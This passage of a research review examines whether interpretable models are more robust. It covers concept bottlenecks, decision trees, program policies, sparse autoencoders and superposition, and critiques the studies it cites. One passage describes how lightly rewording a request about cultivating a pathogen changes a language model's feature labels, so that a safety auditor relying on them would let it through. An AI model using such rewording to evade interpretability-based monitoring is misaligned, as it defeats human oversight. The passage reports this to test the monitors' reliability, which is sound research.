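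Removing a spurious feature can also make a model less accurate on some cases, which an average can hide. The combined method raised accuracy on harmless lesions without a patch from 56% to 70%, but lowered accuracy on cancers from 80% to 70%. The ordinary network had probably treated the absence of a patch as a sign of cancer, which produced many false alarms but also helped it catch real cancers. A hospital using the repaired network would have to check how many more cancers it missed, and might need to refer patients at a lower score.

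## Are models built from human concepts, rules or trees more robust?

In Heo and colleagues' experiments, people marked the pixels that a network should ignore. A designer can go further and build a model that decides only from concepts people have named, or replace the network with a decision tree or a short program. People can then understand the model itself, rather than an explanation written afterwards. Such an explanation leaves the network unchanged, but a model of this kind may respond to altered inputs quite differently from the original network.

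### Concept bottlenecks and changed backgrounds

A concept bottleneck model works in two steps. Given a photograph $x$ of a bird, a network $g$ first scores a fixed list of concepts, such as "black wings" or "curved beak". A second and usually much simpler function $f$ then predicts the species from those scores alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

Someone who sees that the model has wrongly scored "black wings" can correct the score, and $f$ recalculates the answer.

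In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained models that first predict human concepts from an image, then use only those concepts to predict the answer. They used 112 concepts to tell 200 species of bird apart and 10 to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. They tried training the two parts separately, one after the other, and jointly. An ordinary network misidentified 17.5% of the birds, the jointly trained model 19.9% and the other two about 24%. On the X-rays, the concept models did about as well as the ordinary network. Replacing two of the ten predicted concept scores with their true values, which mostly came from a single radiologist, cut the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 3. The researchers simulated these corrections, so the result doesn't show how well a doctor would choose what to correct.

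They also tested robustness to distribution shift by cutting each bird out of its photograph and pasting it onto a new background. In the training pictures, each species had its own kind of background, so all robins might appear against the sky. In the test pictures, the researchers shuffled the backgrounds. The ordinary network misclassified 63% of the test pictures, and the three bottleneck models misclassified between 48% and 50%.

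Koh and colleagues' explanation is that several species share each concept, so a network learning "black wings" sees them against many backgrounds and links them less strongly to any one place. This is plausible, but a bottleneck model could still learn which places go with black wings, although it would have more to memorise. In the training pictures the place determined the species, and all birds of a species had the same concept labels, so the place also determined every concept. On the shuffled backgrounds, about 7% of the concept predictions were wrong, or eight of the 112 for each bird, which was twice the rate on the original photographs.

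The gain also depends on which concepts people choose. A list that included "surrounded by trees" would encourage the mistake that the bottleneck is supposed to prevent. Koh and colleagues don't expect an arbitrary set of concepts to make a model more robust.

A concept score can also carry information that its name doesn't suggest, a problem known as leakage. When Koh and colleagues trained one joint X-ray model mainly to get the final grade right, its concept scores matched the real concepts so poorly that correcting them made the grade slightly worse. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) finds that concept accuracy doesn't fully reveal such problems. It proposes measuring whether the parts of the network that support a concept form one coherent group. Models that scored better on this measure tended to be less sensitive to irrelevant surroundings.

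### Whether people object to an irrelevant concept

A model that relies on the background might be easy to repair if people noticed the problem and objected. *When more precision is worse* (Müller and Klausing, 2026) tested this with 59 participants, who saw photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a simulated AI's verdict on whether the situation was dangerous. Five more photographs, which the AI supposedly treated as similar, explained each verdict. The AI was apparently using the background if all five had the same background as the original, and ignoring it if the backgrounds varied.

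The researchers varied three relevant features in the same way: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they faced and what they were doing. Participants rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Feature | Same in all five photographs | Varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

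Participants were right to prefer a precise match on distance, which affects danger. Because the background doesn't affect danger, an AI with a more general concept would cope better in a new place. Yet participants gave it no credit for this, and the small difference in the last row was not statistically significant. Only five people rated varied backgrounds at least five points higher, while 14 rated them at least five points lower. When the distance varied, participants preferred the AI that kept the background the same.

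An instruction video had warned participants that concepts could be too similar to the original picture and that this might make the AI less robust. The participants were not railway experts, and they rated the AI's overall performance instead of looking for faults, so a direct question about the background might have produced better answers. Still, the result is a problem for the argument that people will remove spurious features once they can see them.

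### Concept bottlenecks under attack

The bottleneck offers less protection against an attacker, because $g$ is still a neural network that takes pixels as input. Small changes to a picture can make $g$ predict the wrong concepts, which then become the input to $f$.

*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* measures how far the concept scores must move before $f$ changes its answer. In a model that used 312 concepts to recognise 15 species, the average distance was only 0.46, where each score can range from 0 to 1. The paper reports that training models to keep their scores further from the boundaries between species raised the distance to more than 4,200 while keeping accuracy within 2.2% of the original, but these two figures come from different settings. At the paper's recommended setting, the distance was 14.3 and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. At the setting with a distance above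 4,200, accuracy was 61.6%.

If all 312 scores lie between 0 and 1, the reported distances can't describe changes that real concept scores could undergo. No two lists of scores can be more than $\sqrt{312}\approx17.7$ apart, but if two correctly classified birds of different species were each 14.3 from the boundary between them, their lists would be at least 28.6 apart.

Even a large distance between concept lists would not guarantee robustness to changed pixels. If $g$ can magnify a change by a factor of up to $L$, moving the concept scores by a distance $s$ requires changing the picture by at least $s/L$. With $s=0.46$ and $L=1{,}000$, that guarantees safety only against changes smaller than 0.00046. The study also does not compare these models with a network that lacks a bottleneck, so it shows that they can be fragile but not that the concepts cause the fragility.

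The step from concepts to answer need not add any weakness of its own. Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, studied models in which $g$ gives probabilities for attributes such as a traffic sign's shape and colour. The second part is a probabilistic circuit, which stores the joint probabilities of attributes and classes in a form that allows exact calculation. If $a=(a_1,\dots,a_K)$ is one combination of attributes, the model's prediction is

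$$P(y\mid x)=\sum_{a}P(y\mid a)\prod_{k=1}^{K}P(a_k\mid x)$$

They proved that an attack can't change the class probabilities more than it changes the probabilities of the attribute combinations. That second change is at most the sum of the changes for the separate attributes.

Suppose that only the shape matters, and an attack lowers the probability of "circle" from 0.9 to 0.6 and raises "triangle" from 0.1 to 0.4. If the circuit gives "no entry" a probability of 1 for a circle and 0.2 for a triangle, its prediction for "no entry" falls from 0.92 to 0.68. This drop of 0.24 is smaller than the 0.3 change in each shape's probability. The circuit can't enlarge the change because it only averages probabilities. An ordinary linear layer has no such limit, and a weight of 20 would turn a shift of 0.3 into a shift of 6 in a class's score.

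The theorem assumes that the attributes are independent of one another once the picture is known, and that the attack reaches the circuit only through $g$. It limits how far the probabilities can move, but even a tiny change can reverse the answer if two classes start at 51% and 49%. Under these assumptions, the circuit doesn't make the probabilities more fragile, but any fragility in $g$ remains.

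Chen and Zhao then changed the calculation so that a class also gets credit for combinations that are nearly right. If the valid combinations for different classes always differ in at least three attributes, an input with one wrong attribute is still closest to the right class. In one test, each picture showed five handwritten digits, and the valid combinations for different classes differed in all five. Under an attack that could change each pixel of one digit by up to 0.11, the original circuit model got less than 40% right and the new version got more than 80% right.

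The researchers restricted the datasets to combinations with these large differences, so the test suited the method. The attacks also targeted the attributes, and attacking the final answer directly might have worked better. On traffic signs, the circuit models' advantage over other concept bottlenecks shrank as the attacks grew stronger, because an attack on one attribute also caused errors in the others. Chen and Zhao suspect that the network had learned to infer one attribute from another, since diamond-shaped signs in that dataset were always white. Adversarial training of $g$ reduced the problem.

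The new calculation helps through redundancy, as in the earlier example of a hundred equally reliable features, so a shorter, more readable list of attributes would reduce the improvement. But a model with too much tolerance stops using the picture. When the researchers let every combination count as nearly right for every class, accuracy was 29.9% with or without an attack.

### A direct comparison on music

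Hoedt, Flexer and Widmer (2025), in *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?*, came closest to directly testing whether using human concepts protects a model from attack. Their models rated eight emotional qualities, such as tension and tenderness, in 360 excerpts from film soundtracks. One network predicted the ratings directly from a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency is over time. A concept bottleneck model first predicted seven musical qualities, including melodiousness and dissonance, then combined them with a linear layer to predict the emotional ratings.

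The researchers used a third network, with the same seven-unit layer but no training on the musical qualities, to test whether the narrow layer alone made a difference. They also trained adversarial versions of the two networks without concepts. They trained every model ten times from different random starts. The results on untouched music were as follows.

| Model | Average correlation with people's ratings | Average error |
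|---|---|---|
| Direct network | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Narrow layer without concepts | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Concept bottleneck | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Direct network, adversarially trained | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Narrow layer, adversarially trained | 0.66 | 0.10 |

The attack followed the gradient for up to 1,000 steps to make the ratings as wrong as possible, changing each value in the spectrogram by at most 0.001. It increased the error far more in the two ordinary networks than in the concept bottleneck. The bottleneck's error rose about as much as that of the adversarially trained networks, although the bottleneck was not trained on attacked excerpts. Hoedt and colleagues show these increases as box plots without stating their size, and report that the bottleneck's advantage over each ordinary network was statistically significant.

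This is encouraging evidence for the simplification view, and the third network helps to rule out the narrow layer as the cause. But the concept bottleneck was also trained on 5,000 clips that musicians had rated for the seven qualities, while the other networks were trained only on the 360 excerpts, which were among those clips. The more varied training data could have made the bottleneck more robust even if the ratings had nothing to do with emotion. Training a network on all 5,000 clips with different labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

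The attack may also have been weak. Its step size was 0.002, twice the permitted change, so each step pushed values to one end of the permitted range and couldn't settle in between. The researchers chose these settings by a search on separate data, but they report no second kind of attack or check for gradient masking. The significance test appears to count the same 36 test excerpts once for each of the ten training runs, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

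The concept bottleneck and adversarial training reduced accuracy by about the same amount, both bringing the correlation down to about 0.67. Hoedt and colleagues say the bottleneck takes less computation. This is very likely true, because adversarial training ran an attack of up to 50 steps on its training batches in every fifth pass through the data. They didn't measure training times, though, and the bottleneck required musicians to rate thousands of clips. In preliminary experiments, adding adversarial training to the bottleneck made it even more robust but further reduced its accuracy on clean music.

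### When a small tree can be robust

A decision tree is a branching series of tests on single features, such as whether a patient is over 75, with an answer at the end of each path. Its simple form makes exact proofs possible. In *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021) asked what the data must be like for a small, accurate and robust tree to exist.

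Three features that are each +1 or −1 give eight possible inputs. Any two inputs differ by 2 in at least one feature, so a rule that copies the label of the nearest input withstands every shift smaller than 1, whatever the labels are. Consider two ways of labelling the inputs.

- Under majority labelling, the label is +1 if at least two features are +1. A model can give one point for each feature above zero and answer +1 for two points or more. No shift smaller than 1 can change the points.
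- Under parity labelling, the label is +1 if an odd number of features are +1. Each feature alone is right half the time, which is no better than guessing, and a tree must ask about all three on every path.

The inputs are equally far apart in both cases, so separation allows a robust model but doesn't guarantee a small tree. The difference in size grows quickly with the number of features. With 21 features, a majority score needs 21 conditions, while Moshkovitz and colleagues' theorem implies that a tree needs a size of at least $0.1\times2^{21}$, or about 210,000, to get 60% of parity labels right. Tree size is a poor measure of comprehensibility here, because the rule "count the +1s and see whether the total is odd" is easy to understand.

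A small model is guaranteed under a stronger condition. Suppose that every feature lies between −1 and 1, and some non-negative weights $w_i$ that add up to 1 satisfy

$$y\sum_i w_i x_i\ \ge\ \gamma$$

for every example, where $\gamma>0$ is the margin. With majority labelling of three features, weights of one third give a margin of one third. Parity labelling has no such weights.

The margin guarantees that some question about a single feature gives the right answer more than half the time. If we choose feature $i$ with probability $w_i$ and a threshold at random between −1 and 1, and answer +1 when the feature is above the threshold, the chance of answering +1 is $(1+\sum_i w_i x_i)/2$. The chance of a right answer is therefore at least $(1+\gamma)/2$ for every example, and at least one question must do as well as this average. In the majority case, the guaranteed accuracy is 67%, and asking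 about any one feature gives the right answer 75% of the time.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' algorithm adds such questions one at a time, giving more weight to examples that the earlier questions got wrong. Each question contributes one point to a score, which decides the answer. The score needs at most on the order of $\log(1/\epsilon)/\gamma^2$ questions to reach an error rate of $\epsilon$, however many features there are. The size of an ordinary tree built from the same questions can also be independent of the number of features, but the tree may be fragile, because a small change that flips the answer to the first question can send the input down a different branch.

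To make the score robust, the algorithm moves every training example towards the wrong answer before learning. Every question has the form "is this feature at least this large?", so raising a feature can never lower the score. The worst attack on a positive example therefore lowers every feature as far as allowed, and a model that classifies this version correctly also withstands every smaller change. This guarantees robustness to shifts of up to $\gamma/2$.

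The extra step is a form of adversarial training. The score's simple form makes it possible to find the worst attack without a search, but simplicity alone doesn't make the model robust. The experiments support this reading. The table compares four methods on three of the 13 datasets tested, giving each model's size, its accuracy and the average shift needed to change a correct answer. Features run from 0 to 1. LCPA, an earlier method for learning short scores, ignores robustness.

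| Method | Bank marketing | Heart disease | Spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tree | 31 parts, 90%, 0.50 | 20 parts, 76%, 0.23 | 154 parts, 92%, 0.00 |
| Tree trained for robustness | 27 parts, 90%, 0.50 | 14 parts, 79%, 0.31 | 72 parts, 87%, 0.04 |
| LCPA score | 9 parts, 90%, 0.20 | 12 parts, 82%, 0.14 | 30 parts, 88%, 0.02 |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues' score | 8 parts, 90%, 0.50 | 10 parts, 82%, 0.32 | 6 parts, 79%, 0.05 |

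The LCPA score was the least robust of the four on 10 of the 13 datasets, although it was usually much smaller than the trees. This is probably because it adds up weighted features without thresholds, like the classifier for handwritten fives and sevens, so small shifts in many features accumulate.

Moshkovitz and colleagues' score was the most robust on 11 datasets, but it tied for first on six of them, mostly because the features were yes-or-no answers and every thresholded model put its threshold halfway between 0 and 1. The score sometimes lost a lot of accuracy, as on the spam dataset. On that dataset, moving the training examples further made the score both shorter and more robust, which suggests that training for robustness produced some of the simplicity. However, the researchers measured simplicity by counting parts and did not test whether people understood the scores.

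The guarantee is also much weaker than the measured performance. After the researchers removed the 11% of examples that prevented a clean separation, the heart data had a margin of only about 0.0003. The proof covers only shifts up to half that size, so it has little practical value, although the model withstood an average shift of 0.32.

### Trees and programs that control a system

Researchers have also used trees and programs as policies, meaning rules that choose a system's actions. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) trained trees to imitate neural networks that had learned to play games. In each round, the current tree plays, the network supplies the move it would have made in each situation, and the next tree learns from all the examples so far. The training gives more weight to situations where a wrong move would do serious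 damage.

In the video game Pong, a tree with 769 nodes earned a perfect score using seven numbers that described the ball and paddle. Bastani and colleagues then calculated exactly how far the inputs could shift before the tree changed its move. In five random situations, this distance ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took under three seconds. For a network trained on the same game, a leading verification tool took between 12 and 649 seconds in four of these situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. The tree was much easier to check, but the researchers don't compare its distances with the network's, so their results don't show that it was more robust.

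In a simpler version of Pong, a tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in 50 simulated games. When Bastani and colleagues tried to prove that it would never lose, they found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle moved back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network didn't make this mistake. They fixed the fault either by adding a question to the tree or by making the paddle slightly longer, and proved that neither repaired version could lose. Simplifying the network had introduced an error, but it had also made it possible to find the error and prove that no others remained after the repair. The network might have had undiscovered errors of its own.

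The proofs are narrow in scope. A tree with three nodes was enough to balance a pole on a moving cart, but its safety proof covered only the first ten time steps and used approximate physics. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also objects that people can't work through the larger trees this method produces. A computer can quickly verify a tree with 769 nodes, but a person may not be able to predict what it will do.

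In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) extracted short programs for driving a simulated racing car. Engineers supply an outline, and the method searches within it for a program that imitates a trained network. The outline let a program switch between standard controllers, which respond to the gap between a sensor reading and its target, the accumulated gap, and how fast the reading is changing. One program for acceleration used only two of the 29 available sensors.

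The programs were slower than the networks on the two training tracks, at 62 seconds a lap against 54 on one and 159 against 110 on the other. On four unseen tracks, the programs were faster.

| Unseen track | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|
| CG track 2 | Crashed after 1,608 m | Finished, 1 min 41 s a lap |
| E-Road | Crashed after 1,902 m | Finished, 1 min 52 s a lap |
| Alpine 2 | Crashed after 1,688 m | Finished, 3 min 17 s a lap |
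| Ruudskogen | Crashed after 3,232 m | Finished, 3 min 20 s a lap |

The programs were also more robust to faulty sensors. When the two most important sensors each failed at random half the time, the network crashed within 21 metres on one training track and 71 on the other, while the programs covered 1,976 and 1,477 metres. Both experiments test robustness to distribution shift, not to attacks.

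These differences are very large, but speed could explain part of them. The programs drove more slowly and steered more smoothly, which makes a crash on an unfamiliar bend less likely. A fairer comparison would include a network rewarded for driving slowly and given the same few sensors as the programs. Two of the unseen tracks, Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen, were also unusually hard for this kind of network. *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it could not reliably learn to finish a lap on either track, even when it trained there. Some of the programs' robustness probably came from the engineers' outline, which incorporated decades of knowledge about control.

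Verma and colleagues proved limits on how much small changes in recent readings could change a program's acceleration or steering. For instance, if recent engine-speed readings changed by less than 0.006 in total, the acceleration command changed by less than 0.49. They also proved that the acceleration command always stayed between −54.53 and 53.03, but this had no practical use because the simulator already restricted commands to a narrower range.

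### Simplified stand-ins for a language model

No one has a short tree or program that could replace a large language model. Researchers instead build a simplified stand-in for each layer and interpret that. One kind, a sparse autoencoder, rewrites a layer's activity as a few active features from a large dictionary, then reconstructs the activity from them. Another, a transcoder, uses a few active features to imitate the calculation that part of a layer performs. Each feature gets a label summarising the texts that activate it.

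In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) tested whether these interpretations stay the same when a request is reworded. In their example, a request about cultivating a pathogen had strongest features whose labels referred to disease. After a slight paraphrase, the labels referred to workplace culture, so a safety auditor who relied on them would have let the request through.

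The researchers compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording, for nine combinations of language model and stand-in. Replacing a single word with a synonym left about 11 to 18 of the 20 in place, averaged over the layers. When another language model rephrased the whole sentence, only about 5 to 14 remained. In the worst layer of one model, about 2 did. The researchers tried only some possible rewordings, so others might change the features even more.

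A change in the features doesn't prove that the stand-in is wrong, because the language model may itself be responding differently. Ladner and Althoff therefore measured how far the two can drift apart. Let $M$ be the calculation in the original layer, $R$ the stand-in and $\mathcal H$ a region of internal values around a sentence and its rewordings. A verifier tries to prove that

$$\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \|M(h)-R(h)\|_\infty\ \le\ \delta$$

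so that none of the numbers in the two outputs differs by more than $\delta$ anywhere in the region. For a sparse autoencoder, $M(h)$ is just $h$, since its task is to reproduce the layer's activity. Attacks give a lower bound on the same maximum.

For an early layer of GPT-2, the verifier proved that the autoencoder's error stayed below 1. Rewording a sentence changed the layer's own activity by similar amounts, so this limit isn't very reassuring. In later layers, both the proven limit and the errors found by attacks were larger, so the higher limit wasn't just the result of a cautious proof method. The transcoders were generally less accurate than the autoencoders, as expected given their harder task.

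Ladner and Althoff then retrained the autoencoder for GPT-2's sixth layer to keep its error small across the whole region. This lowered the proven limit by about 90% and reduced the number of active features by 81%, to an average of about 14. Here too, training against worst-case inputs produced a simpler representation. The experiment didn't test whether people find the new features easier to use.

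Even after retraining, the researchers could prove that only two or three of the 20 strongest features would survive every change in the region. They attribute this mainly to GPT-2, which changed its next-word prediction for 21% of single-synonym replacements. An accurate stand-in for a fragile model has to change when the model does, so stable features would be desirable only if the model itself were robust. The proofs also cover only one layer at a time. To certify the whole model, each layer's proven safe region would have to contain everything the previous layer could produce, but the sixth layer's region was still about five times too small.

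## Does the number of features packed into a network link the two properties?

Researchers build sparse autoencoders, like those that Ladner and Althoff tested, because single neurons are often hard to interpret. One neuron might respond to dog snouts, red cars and handwriting. A leading explanation for this is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. If the overlap also helped attackers, reducing it would make the network both easier to understand and harder to fool.

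### Two features in one number

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the idea in networks small enough to inspect completely. The input $x$ is a list of feature values, most of them zero. The network compresses it into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top Wx+b)$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature, $b$ is a list of adjustable constants, and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero.

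In the smallest case, the network stores two features in one number. With $W=(1,-1)$ and $b=0$, that number is $h=x_1-x_2$, and the network recovers

$$x'=\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\ \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2-x_1)\big)$$

If only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, but if both are present with a value of 1, $h$ is zero and the network misses both. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate when sharing $h$ still gives a lower average error. If each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other, the average squared error from sharing is $2p^2$. Storing one feature and ignoring the other gives an error of $p$. With $p=0.1$, sharing gives an error of 0.02 instead of 0.1. Elhage's group found that networks trained on rarely active features learned to share dimensions, for example by arranging five features as a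 pentagon in two dimensions.

Sharing makes $h$ ambiguous. A value of 0.7 could mean that the first feature is at 0.7, or that it is at 1 while the second is at 0.3. Sharing also causes interference, meaning that a change in one feature disturbs the network's estimate of another. An attacker can therefore lower the estimate of the first feature from 1 to 0.7 by raising the second from 0 to 0.3, without changing the first.

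Small overlaps add up as the number of features grows. Suppose 100 features, each with a direction of length 1, are spread evenly through 20 dimensions. The squares of one feature's overlaps with all 100 directions, including its own, sum to $100/20=5$. Ignoring ReLU and $b$, an attacker who changes the input by a vector of length 0.1 can move the estimate of that feature by up to $0.1\times\sqrt5\approx0.22$. Without overlap, the limit would be 0.1. Ordinary inputs cause much less error, because few features are active at once and a negative $b$ removes small disturbances.

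Elhage and colleagues tested attacks that made changes a tenth as long as the average input. They calculated the harmful changes directly because gradient masking had weakened ordinary gradient attacks. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed and closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training on attacks 80% as long as the input.

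They hesitated to extend this to real networks, with good reason. In the toy model, the attacker changes the features directly, but someone attacking an image classifier can only change pixels. The earlier layers determine which combinations of features those changes can activate.

A neuron can also respond to several features even when those features don't overlap. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features stored at right angles to each other but diagonally to the neurons. Each neuron responds to both features, but the features don't interfere with each other. A network could therefore be hard to read neuron by neuron without having this particular weakness.

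### What a sparse autoencoder estimates

In a toy model, researchers know the features because they made them. In a real network, they have to estimate them. A sparse autoencoder turns the list $a$ of a layer's activity into a longer list $z$ and back again:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a+c),\qquad a'=W_{\text{dec}}\,z$$

Training minimises

$$\|a-a'\|^2+\lambda\sum_i|z_i|$$

The second term penalizes every active entry, so most entries of $z$ end up at zero. Some versions instead keep only a fixed number of the largest entries. For the two features stored in one number, a good autoencoder would learn the directions $+1$ and $-1$. It would turn $h=0.7$ into $(0.7,0)$ and $h=-0.4$ into $(0,0.4)$, so each entry would again represent one feature. It would still be wrong if the true feature values that produced 0.7 were 1 and 0.3.

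An autoencoder returns a list of features whether or not the network uses them, and it may split one feature into several. Shi and colleagues describe autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting points. Feature counts from autoencoders are therefore rough estimates, more useful for comparing two networks than for counting the features in either one.

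### Changing overlap and changing robustness

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the link in both directions in toy models with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They measured superposition by summing the squared weights in $W$ and dividing by the number of dimensions. Each stored feature has a direction of length about 1, so the result is roughly the number of stored features per dimension.

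The researchers first trained 30 models on data in which features were active anywhere from all the time to a tenth of the time. Rarer features produced more superposition, and models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable. With the calculated attacks that Elhage's group used, the correlation was about 0.99. They then trained models adversarially on the same kinds of data. These models stored fewer features per dimension, and in one pair they examined closely, the robust model had about half as much interference as the ordinary one.

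This is good causal evidence for toy models, but the arrangement of features must matter as well as their number. Vulnerability dropped when features settled into opposite pairs, as in the two-feature example, even though they shared dimensions. Adversarially trained models were also often more robust than their level of superposition predicted.

Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in real networks, so they tested only whether robustness affects it. They fitted sparse autoencoders to the activity of four ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet, one in the ordinary way and three against attacks of increasing strength. With the same number of active entries, the autoencoders reconstructed the activity of the more robust networks more accurately. They interpret this as a sign of less superposition and write that they have no other hypothesis to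 explain it.

Robust training might make a network discard detail. In the extreme case, if a layer's activity always lay along a single line, an autoencoder could reconstruct it easily no matter how many features had contributed to it. The researchers standardised each network's activity, which corrects for differences in overall scale but not for lost detail.

They also counted how many autoencoder entries became active when they attacked a picture. In the network's last stage, a multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, or 2.8 times. In earlier stages the increase was between 1.1 and 1.4 times, and a one-step attack hardly changed the count in the last stage. These figures reflect a September 2025 correction to a plotting error that had exaggerated the difference between clean and attacked pictures. The count would rise if attacks worked through many interfering features, but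 it would also rise if attacks produced activity unlike anything in the autoencoder's training data, which the autoencoder could approximate only by combining many entries.

### Attacks that make use of interference

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) studied classifiers, where overlap is easier to measure because each class has its own known direction in the last layer. In their artificial task, first reported in October 2025, the input contains separate evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the most evidence. The network must compress this evidence into a narrower layer before it scores the classes.

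Suppose four classes share two dimensions, with class directions pointing right, up, left and down. Opposite classes lie on the same line, so the score for "right" is the evidence for "right" minus the evidence for "left". An attacker changes each piece of evidence by 0.03.

| | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence before the attack | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Score before the attack | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.50 | −0.40 |
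| Evidence after the attack | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Score after the attack | 0.44 | 0.46 | −0.44 | −0.46 |

"Right" still has the most evidence, but the network now answers "up". The attacker caused this partly by changing the evidence for "left" and "down", which should not have mattered. With four dimensions, the network could score each class by its own evidence and would still answer "right".

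In general, the most effective attack of a given length from class $j$ to class $k$ follows the direction

$$\delta\ \propto\ W_e^\top(w_k-w_j)$$

where $W_e$ compresses the input and $w_j$ and $w_k$ are the class directions. Attacks found by following the gradient matched this direction closely, with an average cosine between 0.92 and 0.97. That sounds more impressive than it is. In a linear network like this one, the formula is simply the gradient of the difference between the two scores, so a gradient attack should roughly follow it whatever makes the network weak.

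Experiments that change how much the class directions overlap give better evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the directions became perpendicular and all 1,000 attempted attacks failed. When the number of dimensions was fixed, adding classes lowered accuracy under attack. But the attacks failed completely partly because of the task. A network that scores each class by its own evidence is right on every input in this task, so an attacker can't change its answer without changing the correct answer. An image classifier would still be wrong about some possible pictures, however wide its layers were.

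The account also helps explain why an attack designed for one network often fools another. Only 5% of attacks transferred between networks when the training data let the class directions differ from one training run to the next, but 98% transferred when correlations in the data forced the directions into nearly the same arrangement.

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a narrow layer just before the classification step of vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, they measured how attacks changed the scores of classes other than the original and the target. The overlap between class directions predicted these changes well when the layer had two dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) but poorly when it had ten (0.16). Without the narrow layer, increasing the penalty on large weights reduced the number of dimensions that the network effectively used from 29 to 6 and raised the correlation from 0.14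 to 0.79. This fits Barsbey and colleagues' finding that networks confined to a few directions are fragile, and it resembles the feature compression that Gao and colleagues blame for fragility.

But these correlations describe the pattern of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Shi and colleagues note that the transformers' accuracy under attack stayed low and roughly flat as the layer's width changed. If overlap between class directions had been the transformers' main weakness, widening the layer should have made them much more robust. Overlap in earlier layers might still matter, but the main experiments measured only the last layer. Stevinson and colleagues conclude only that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, not that it is necessary, which seems right.

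### Which features adversarial training drops

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by making a model drop its non-robust features, which leaves fewer features to store. The evidence comes from toy models like those of Gorton and Lewis, also with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Elimadi made 30 features strong, with values up to 6, and 70 weak, with values up to 0.2. The weak features represent non-robust ones because an attacker can easily overwhelm them.

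Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 features at all four levels of sparsity tested, while ordinary training dropped none at the two highest levels. The set-up made this result very likely. At the highest level, about three strong features are active at a time, with values near 5.7, so the average input has a length of roughly 9.4. The attacker can change the input by a tenth of that length, or about 0.9, which is more than four times the largest value a weak feature can have. A model can't recover such a feature reliably under attack, and ignoring the feature adds little error, since the squared error is at most 0.04.

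Elimadi also chose the range of sparsity in which adversarial training consistently dropped more features than ordinary training, and acknowledges that the toy setting is only an approximation. The toy models reconstruct their inputs rather than predict labels, whereas the non-robust features in Ilyas and colleagues' dataset experiments were useful for classification. The result therefore clearly shows that this mechanism can operate, but it is weak evidence that the mechanism explains what happens in image classifiers or language models.

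Elimadi also reports that the dropped features interfered more with the others. This result is harder to assess because the formula given for interference compares the 20 hidden dimensions with each other instead of comparing the 100 features.

If the explanation is right, weak features would be a third factor that causes both problems, by crowding the network's limited space and by giving an attacker something easy to change. Widening a layer until no features overlapped would remove the crowding, but an attacker could still change the weak features. Allen-Zhu and Li's feature purification suggests another route, in which adversarial training cleans each feature without discarding any.

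### When robust networks have more features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found in *Superposition as Lossy Compression* that adversarial training does not always reduce superposition, which it should do if superposition were the main cause of vulnerability.

They fitted a sparse autoencoder to a layer and calculated each entry's share $p_i$ of the total activity over many inputs. The effective number of features is

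$$F=\exp\big(H(p)\big),\qquad H(p)=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$$

and dividing by the number of neurons $N$ gives the measure of superposition, $\psi=F/N$. Suppose an autoencoder finds four features in a layer of two neurons. If each accounts for a quarter of the activity, $H=\ln4$, so $F=4$ and $\psi=2$. If one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each, $H\approx0.94$, so $F\approx2.6$ and $\psi\approx1.3$. A rarely used feature counts for less than a common one.

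In toy models, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with a reference value calculated from the true weights. In real networks, it depends on the autoencoder's settings, so Bereska and colleagues recommend using it for comparisons, not as a literal count of features.

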